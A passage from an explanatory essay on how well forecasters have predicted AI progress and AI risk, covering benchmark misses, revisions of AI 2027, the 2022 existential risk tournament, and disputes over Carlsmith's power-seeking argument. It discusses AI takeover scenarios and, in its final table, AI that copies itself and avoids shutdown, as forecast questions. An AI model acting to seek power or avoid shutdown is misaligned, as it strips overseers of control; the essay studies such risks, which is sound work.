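Here p₀ is the starting score, t is the elapsed time and d is the time the odds take to double. Suppose a score starts at 2% and the odds double every three months.

| Months | Adding two points every three months | Doubling the odds every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% |
| 6 | 6% | 8% |
| 12 | 10% | 25% |
| 18 | 14% | 57% |
| 24 | 18% | 84% |

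The two forecasts are the same after three months but 66 points apart after two years. This explains only some of the misses, however. On the MATH test, the forecast rise from about 7% to 12.7% in a year already meant that the odds of a correct answer would double, but they rose almost fourteenfold.

The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking ability, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that people had given for their answers and found that some forecasters hadn't used the trend in past scores at all. Some had written only that the test looked hard. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would bring unwelcome attention.

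Extending a trend would not always have helped. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters predicted nearly 90% because scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. The score stopped at 81%, and Epoch AI could not fully explain why. Forecasters who extended past revenue growth, which many took to be two- or threefold a year, still predicted well below the actual revenue.

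Todd says that he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since. He has made too few forecasts for anyone to be sure of this, but one would hope for this kind of improvement when results come back within months.

### *AI 2027* and the revisions of 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed forecast to be checked so far. It is a month-by-month story, with numbers, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but that there was a better than even chance it would take longer. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had written a similar scenario in 2021 about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of his co-authors, describes that earlier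 scenario as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of what followed. This assessment comes from a friend, and the 2021 scenario did exaggerate how effective AI propaganda would be.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with events. They gave each prediction a pace, with 100% meaning that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 50% meaning half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%, then raised it to about 75% in July as more data came in. An August review put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined.

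The single figure combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion by September 2026, compared with the $38 billion predicted for the scenario's leading company. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to get about 65%, but a plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%. On METR's time horizon, the pace is either 1.04 or 0.66, depending on whether one uses the curve they intended or the one they published with the scenario, which contained an error.

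A pace can be turned into a new date by stretching the scenario's timetable:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

The scenario came out in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the events it places at the start of 2027 would happen in December 2027. At 75%, they become 28 months, and the events would happen in August 2027. These dates assume that the rest of the story will happen in the predicted order and at a steady pace, and neither is certain. For example, the scenario had China merging its AI projects into one by August 2026, and there was no sign of this.

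The group that wrote the scenario grades its own predictions, but it publishes its scoring and includes unfavorable results. It also started with numerical predictions that could be proved wrong, which most futurists in earlier decades did not. This is still one scenario by one small group, and it is too early to test the predictions about superintelligence, which matter most for AI risk.

The group's forecasts have since moved a good deal in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group defines this as the point where an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to the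 middle of 2028, partly because he now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Over two years, the faster rate means 64-fold growth instead of about 21-fold.

By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave Halstead's median as January 2029 and Lifland's as January 2030, with an 80% range for Lifland of June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were more than two years apart, although the three forecasters share a model, a website and most of their evidence.

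The sharpest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. All of them now think it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows progress. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

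Others also now expect superhuman AI sooner. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports on experts who now think superintelligence may come as soon as 2027, and the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Early in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030. These changes of mind are not independent, since Patel relies on the same METR estimate and worked on the essay with a co-author of *AI 2027*.

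Nobody can score the new forecasts yet, because none of these dates has arrived, but the old ones already look poor. Less than three months before the November revision, the group's most aggressive forecast was a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by then. If the METR estimate is right, people who follow AI full time and expect rapid change were badly surprised within three months. But METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration at Anthropic were anything from 1.3 to 3. If it is 1.3, and AI accounts for the same share of it, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, and the group may have overreacted.

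### Real work and the wider economy

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks that forecasters have been extrapolating the wrong trend. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own research work. For the same AI models, the extrapolated horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those measured at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those measured at Google. The horizons projected in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as those measured at either company. The gap also grew between June and October 2026.

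Naam also compares the two companies' figures with the best system of September 2026, which has an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's measured figure and 177 times Google's. Inside the companies, AI could complete tasks with 80% reliability only if they would take a person no more than about 12 minutes at OpenAI or nine at Google. These larger ratios are less fair than the factors of 33 and 41, because they compare the best system anywhere with what other companies were using.

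The gap exists partly because a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark. Such tasks are tidier than real work, where goals are vague and many things happen at once. METR accepts this and is trying to make its tests more realistic. Epoch AI makes the same point about RE-Bench, whose research tasks give quick, clear feedback and don't involve millions of lines of code, as real AI research does.

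The size of the gap depends heavily on the standard of reliability. In its own account of the data in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. By that measure, AI looks much stronger than it does when described as reliable for only 12 minutes. Some of the tasks may also be impossible, as Naam acknowledges. If 15% of them were, AI would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

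Another objection is that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not released comparable data and, according to Naam, made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report. The case for very fast progress therefore rests largely on unpublished data from Anthropic, and the case against it largely on published data from OpenAI and Google, so each could be accurate for the companies it covers.

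Naam's figures weaken the inference from benchmark scores to what AI can do in the world, as does the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, where AI helped much less than forecasters had expected. The forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores were still wrong, because they were forecasting the scores themselves. A risk forecaster could be right about every benchmark and still misjudge when AI will be able to carry out the long, messy tasks that the main routes to catastrophe require.

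Forecasts about the wider economy have held up well so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by 2026, and there hasn't been one. They deserve only modest credit, since employment and GDP rarely change dramatically within two years and anyone who assumed business as usual would have done as well. But customers have paid AI companies far more than almost everyone predicted, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI impresses people more than it helps them.

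## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a forecasting record carries over to AI risk. From June to October 2022, superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions about AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change. Some questions had deadlines in 2024 and others in 2100, so researchers can now score the early answers and compare the scores with the same people's estimates of extinction risk.

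### Participants, stages and prizes

The tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. (The post on the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute swaps these two figures, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.) The experts mostly worked in university departments, research labs and think tanks. The expert forecasts on AI come from only about 30 AI specialists, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts just 14 biosecurity specialists.

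These experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, versus 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Specialists willing to spend months arguing about human extinction probably worry about it more than their colleagues do, which would raise the experts' estimates, though nobody has measured by how much.

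Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

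The tournament had 59 questions, many with several deadlines, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions. Ezra Karger, the lead researcher, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris's *#200*, 2024) that they did this because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from people finding AI annoying to human extinction, so nobody could compare them.

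The prizes were harder to design because no organiser can pay someone for correctly predicting extinction. If prizes depended on whether humanity survived, only people who had given low odds of extinction could ever win. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that most of the money therefore rewarded accuracy on the questions for 2024 and 2030, and arguments that persuaded others. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, had told volunteers that they would work in teams on explanations meant to change other people's minds. For the distant questions, the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring.

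### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring pays people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. It works in four steps:

1. The organisers recruit people with good records and divide them into separate groups.
2. Each person studies a question, such as the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and predicts the median answer of another group.
3. When all the answers are in, the organisers compare each prediction with the actual median.
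4. The closer the prediction, the larger the prize.

Participants also gave their own forecasts and predicted what the experts and superforecasters would answer. Suppose a participant put the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, but guessed that the superforecasters would say 1% and the experts 4%. The median was 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, so the guesses were off by 0.62 and 1 percentage points. The score depends only on those two errors, so the participant's own forecast of 10% doesn't affect it.

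Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use an example to explain how guessing other people's opinions can produce good forecasts. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. With no effort they would say zero, after a quick search 100 million, and after serious modelling 500 million. They could all say zero, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the game always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

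The paper also has a more general model. A forecaster submits a number f. The true answer is θ, the average of the other forecasts is f̄, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. The forecaster's payoff is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − cost of effort

and the best forecast to submit is a weighted average:

f = (α × best guess of θ + π × best guess of f̄) / (α + π)

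If a forecaster thinks the others are unbiased, their guess about the risk matches their guess about the others' forecasts, so they can give their real opinion without hurting their chance at the prize. Otherwise, the prize gives them a reason to submit a different number. Someone who believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares equally about the truth and the prize would submit 5.5%. The tournament avoided this by asking for personal forecasts separately, but it then offered no prize for accurate personal forecasts.

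Karger and Monrad's team discuss several other weaknesses, including laziness and collusion between friends on different teams. A forecaster might also ignore a useful fact that the others are unlikely to know. Their remedy for this is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The most important assumption for AI is that people who work hard on a question expect other hard workers to reach the same answer, but well-informed people who have worked on AI risk for years still disagree.

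In June 2021 the same researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned participants to compete on accuracy, to compete on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or to join a control group whose prizes went to random winners. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, accuracy prizes did slightly better than reciprocal scoring.

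Paying people to match superforecasters therefore improved their forecasts nearly as much as paying them for accuracy. But the questions covered only the next four weeks, and the 17 superforecasters in the study were more accurate on them than everyone else, with a median of −0.87. Nobody knows whether the forecasters whose answers people try to match are right about the year 2100. In their 2022 proposal for such tournaments, Karger and colleagues call the method a "silver-standard" measure and advise treating it as an imperfect substitute for real accuracy.

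### The estimates

The table gives the median forecasts for disasters caused by AI.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe** | | | |
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| **Extinction** | | | |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' estimate. The ratio fell to 37 for 2050 and to eight for 2100. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about when AI will become dangerous rather than whether it will.

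But the tournament's lowest estimates deserve little trust. In the researchers' survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting personally on its announcement, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the tournament did not test it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities, because most of the evidence on forecasting comes from questions where the right answer is between 20% and 80%. The superforecasters' estimate of one in a million for extinction by 2030 is best read as "extremely unlikely".

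Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but thought nuclear weapons only a fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction. Participants who thought the risk from AI was high also tended to think the risks from nuclear war and disease were high. This suggests that their estimates for AI partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is, as well as anything they knew about AI.

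Hadshar reports that, despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. When the question was about $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks, the superforecasters, by the end of the tournament, put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

### Four months of argument

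The teams wrote down their main arguments. Those who gave low odds thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI system could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, or invent something new, and might need to succeed only once. Each side also supported its view with a true statement about track records. The sceptics pointed out that people had wrongly predicted advanced AI for decades, while their opponents pointed out that recent progress had been faster than forecasters expected.

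Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially moved the other, despite prizes for persuasion. They find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, since the two groups should then have learned something from each other. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't live to be embarrassed by the result. In support of this explanation, they found that the participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

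This evidence is suggestive, but the first part has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks that only AI far beyond the systems of 2022 would be dangerous should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Sceptics also face the temptation to seek confirmation, and they too will get no embarrassing feedback before 2100 unless there is a disaster.

Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more mundane reasons for the lack of agreement. They had argued in written comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the details were forgotten. Another said strong team identities made people stubborn. Better conversation probably wouldn't have helped much, because a later project also produced very little agreement, even though its participants spent 50 to 100 hours on AI risk alone.

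The experts' and superforecasters' medians hardly moved during four months of discussion, which makes them harder to use. If one group had known important facts that the other lacked, the discussion should have revealed at least some of them, and the medians would have moved. An outsider still has to decide which group to believe, and the obvious way is to check which has been more accurate so far.

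### Scores on the first 38 questions

The institute's report on the first 38 resolved questions came out in September 2025. Those questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The report counts 172 questions in all, apparently treating each deadline as a separate question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

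On AI, though, the experts did better. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
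| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, as have most people who have forecast AI capabilities since 2021, but the superforecasters underestimated it by more. The experts had given each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Much the same advances in language models were behind all four, so together they are closer to one result that favours the experts by a factor of two to four than to four independent results. If they were independent, the four ratios could be multiplied to give about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

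Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

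In both fields, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did. They were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. The AI experts may have known something useful about AI, or specialists may generally expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to be a field that progressed fast. Two fields are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the second would be a reason to discount the AI experts' forecasts in future.

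Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the third percentile of the tournament. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the rules do very well on both. The rule of no change would also give extinction a 0% chance, but that isn't evidence about extinction. The result does show that judgment could add little to forecasts of two years of ordinary events.

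Taking the median of many people's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats five out of six others. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of no change, but no evidence that they beat a forecast that continued the trend. For AI risk, the gain in accuracy is a reason to quote a group's median instead of its most famous member, but it doesn't help in choosing between groups. Pooling everyone who answered the extinction question would give a median close to the superforecasters' figure, but only because 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered it.

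### Whether accurate people worried more or less

The institute also checked whether people who did well on the 38 short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Neither the sceptics nor the worriers were the better forecasters in this tournament. This removes a popular argument for low odds, that the sceptics are better forecasters and so are probably right about AI too, and it also means the worriers can't use the same argument for high odds.

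The correlation doesn't show that forecasting skill fails to carry over to existential risk, because it compares a score with an opinion. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1%. Two good forecasters say 0.5% and 2%, and two poor ones say 0.05% and 20%. The good forecasters are within a factor of two of the truth and the poor ones are off by a factor of 20, so skill has carried over very well. Yet accuracy and the size of the estimate, measured in ratios, are uncorrelated, because each pair has one estimate that is too high and one that is too low by the same factor. The correlation could also be zero if all four had picked their numbers at random. Measuring whether skill carries over would require scores on both kinds of question, and the questions about extinction have no scores.

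A modest relationship could also have gone undetected. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for a good part of anyone's score, which pulls the measured correlation towards zero. The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about carbon capture and other topics, so someone who understood AI unusually well could still get an average score.

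Within both groups, in contrast, people with better reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting others' answers, gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%. The top fifth of experts put it at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all the AI experts.

This is weak evidence for low odds. The top fifth of the experts was five people. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar observes that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may know what their friends think. People also tend to assume that others share their views, so someone with a typical view gets a good score without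 any special insight, and someone with an unusual view gets a bad one even if the view is correct.

### How much of the gap comes from expecting slow progress

If superforecasters gave low odds of extinction because they expected AI to improve slowly, their errors on the benchmarks would be a reason to raise those odds. A survey after the tournament can be used to estimate by how much. The survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation.

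On this assumption, the 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100. In the tournament, the same people had given 0.225% for extinction caused by AI, so their estimate more than quadrupled. Multiplying the median for all the superforecasters by four gives

4 × 0.38% ≈ 1.5%

which is still only half of the 3% that the experts gave without assuming anything about AGI. So a superforecaster who had been entirely wrong about the pace of AI, and who corrected for it in this way, would still be well below the typical expert. Underestimating progress explains part of the gap, and the rest must come from other beliefs, such as how hard advanced AI will be to control or how well people will respond to danger.

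The experts' estimates also rose when they made the same assumption, from 2% to 6% among those who took the survey. Their median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards. The survey also used a different definition of advanced AI, a year in which the world economy is at least 15% larger than in any earlier year. Under that definition the experts said 3% and the superforecasters still said 1%, a factor of three. How much of the disagreement is about progress therefore depends a good deal on what people take "advanced AI" to mean.

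The wording also differed, since the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI and the survey question did not specify that AI had to be the cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had put the probability of extinction from all causes at 1%. Some of the apparent quadrupling may come from people counting other causes, such as nuclear war and disease. If so, expectations about AI explain even less of the gap.

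An error in the other direction is also possible. Someone told to assume AGI "by 2070" may picture it arriving in the 2050s or 2060s. If it arrives before 2030, as several forecasting groups now expect, about 70 years will remain for something to go wrong before 2100, and a consistent forecaster might give more than 1%. People also don't always follow their own conditional forecasts, as the two biosecurity surveys suggested.

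### What the 2030 questions can add

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. Several concern AI's effects outside the laboratory, including labour force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. These test a different kind of knowledge from the questions about benchmark scores. The climate questions cover global temperature, the spread of solar and wind power, and, again, hydrogen and carbon capture. Participants also forecast how many international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths would occur by 2030, and both groups expected about two.

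One question that could separate the groups sharply is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91. Either outcome would depend on one person's judgment of a disputed term and, like the benchmark results, would be evidence about the pace of AI, not its dangers.

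The 2030 results will also allow the institute to test directly whether short-range accuracy carries over to longer horizons, the first step in its planned comparison across horizons. If the people who did well at two years also do well at about eight, that will be some support for trusting good short-range forecasters further ahead, though 2100 is still 70 years beyond the last of those scores. If they don't, it will be hard to justify preferring anyone's estimate for 2100 because of their record in two-year forecasts. The institute also plans to check whether people who are accurate over five to eight years have different views on existential risk. That check will be limited in the same way as the 2025 comparison, because it will again compare scores with opinions.

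The risk forecasts for 2030 will tell researchers almost nothing unless the worst happens. An AI catastrophe before then would favour the experts' 0.35% over the superforecasters' 0.01% by 35 to one. If there is no catastrophe, the ratio is

(1 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0035) ≈ 1.003

so eight years of survival would favour the superforecasters by about a third of one per cent.

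## Forecasters with strong records who disagree about AI risk

Most people with forecasting records in the 2022 tournament gave low odds of an AI catastrophe, but others with comparable records give much higher odds. Scores help distinguish good forecasters from poor ones, but they are of little use for deciding who is right when two good forecasters disagree.

### Samotsvety and Good Judgment's superforecasters

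Samotsvety (2022), which also made the pandemic forecasts described earlier, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, takes over by 2100. In May 2023 a group of superforecasters estimated a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential. The superforecasters were reviewing an argument by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which paid Good Judgment $231,000 for the review.

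Like Good Judgment's superforecasters, Samotsvety has a strong record. Its *Team achievements* lists first places in 2020 and 2021 in the forecasting competition CSET-Foretell, later renamed INFER. In 2021 the team's relative score was −3.259, where lower is better, while the next team had −0.889 and the site's professional forecasters −0.267. Average Brier scores can't differ by more than 2 even on the original scale, so these figures must be totals, which depend on how many questions a team answered as well as how accurately. The winning team had only three members, whereas 11 people made the AI forecasts. But the others have good records too. Members who list a Brier score from Good Judgment Open have scores 18–37% below the median.

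The groups also overlap. Going by the profiles on Samotsvety's website, four of the 11 people behind its AI forecasts are superforecasters. The 11 people's probabilities of AI takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so all four superforecasters gave at least 3%. The answers varied this widely even though the 11 belonged to the same group and had similar records, and most had read or skimmed the same report by Carlsmith.

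| | Samotsvety, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100: 25% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070: 1% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | Existential catastrophe from AI, no deadline: 38% | Existential catastrophe from loss of control of AGI by 2200: 6% |
| AGI within about 20 years | 32% | 12% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 60% |

Samotsvety's 25% and the superforecasters' 1% can't be compared directly because the main questions differ too much. Samotsvety's question covers 30 more years and assumes that no other catastrophe comes before dangerous AI. It is also about takeover rather than existential catastrophe, and the superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Dividing their 1% by 40% implies an estimate of about 2.5% for disempowerment itself. When Samotsvety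 discussed Carlsmith's report, almost all its members seemed to give disempowerment by 2070 at least a 5% chance, and many gave it 10% or more. On that more similar question, the gap may be closer to fourfold than 25-fold.

The forecasts that assume AGI by 2070 are also worded fairly similarly, but they differ by a factor of six. Samotsvety counted every way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, while Good Judgment's superforecasters counted only loss of control, and the two groups may have defined AGI differently. Good Judgment combined its forecasters' answers by taking the median, while Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds, an average based on ratios.

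Samotsvety had recruited some members through social connections, so it had more people from the effective altruism movement than it otherwise would have. Five of the 11 had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining. They gave 14% for takeover and 23% for existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. This suggests the movement's influence accounts for part of the gap, but five people is a very small sample, and 23% is still almost four times the superforecasters' 6%.

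### Where the superforecasters parted from Carlsmith

Carlsmith's argument has six steps, and the probability given to each assumes that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance of catastrophe by 2070.

| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that can plan and act becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
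| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Overall estimate** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps. They thought powerful AI was more likely and safety harder, but they doubted that the damage would grow into a loss of human control. In the 2022 tournament, too, expecting slow progress explained only part of the superforecasters' low odds. The last step is also partly a question of values, and a forecasting record has no bearing on those.

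Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% in 2022. The superforecasters' reviews changed his view somewhat, but not greatly, partly because he was unsure how much to defer to them on long-range questions without arguments he found persuasive.

Eli Lifland, who co-founded Samotsvety and later worked on the AI timelines forecasts, objects to the six steps. In *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk*, he argues that they may push people towards low estimates because they list what must happen for a catastrophe to occur, instead of what must happen for humanity to become safe. Suppose that a catastrophe requires six things, each 60% likely given the ones before it. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If safety requires six such things instead, the probability of safety is about 5% and that of catastrophe is about 95%. Neither list is wrong in itself, but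 a forecaster who sees only one may not notice how much it affects their estimate.

The superforecasters' answers support part of this objection. Their median answers to the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. That could happen even if everyone were consistent, because the medians for the steps don't have to multiply to the median overall estimate. Some individuals with excellent records, however, gave two very different answers to what was meant to be the same question. In an earlier round in September 2022, when 21 superforecasters worked alone, one gave steps that multiply to 0.4% and an overall estimate of 15%.

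The median in that earlier round was 0.3%. It rose to 1% after the superforecasters had discussed the questions as a team and others had joined. The ten with expertise in AI had a lower median (0.15%) than the eight others who gave a single number (0.35%).

### Eight weeks of argument between opposed groups

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find out why such people disagree. In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. It chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and 11 "concerned" participants whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and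 other researchers who knew the subject, and several had strong public forecasting records.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, there are fewer than a million people or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new interest in AI risk among politicians and the public, not to the sceptics' arguments.

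Poor engagement doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued online and in about 35 moderated video calls, and the sceptics also questioned outside specialists. At the end, each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics did not list the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right. That argument is close to Lifland's objection to Carlsmith's six steps, so the sceptics may have missed a point that matters a good deal to the risk estimates.

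The organisers also tested whether the two sides disagreed about the next few years. They collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked for more careful forecasts on four. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk. The table gives medians for some of these events, nearly all with a deadline of 2030.

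| Event | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
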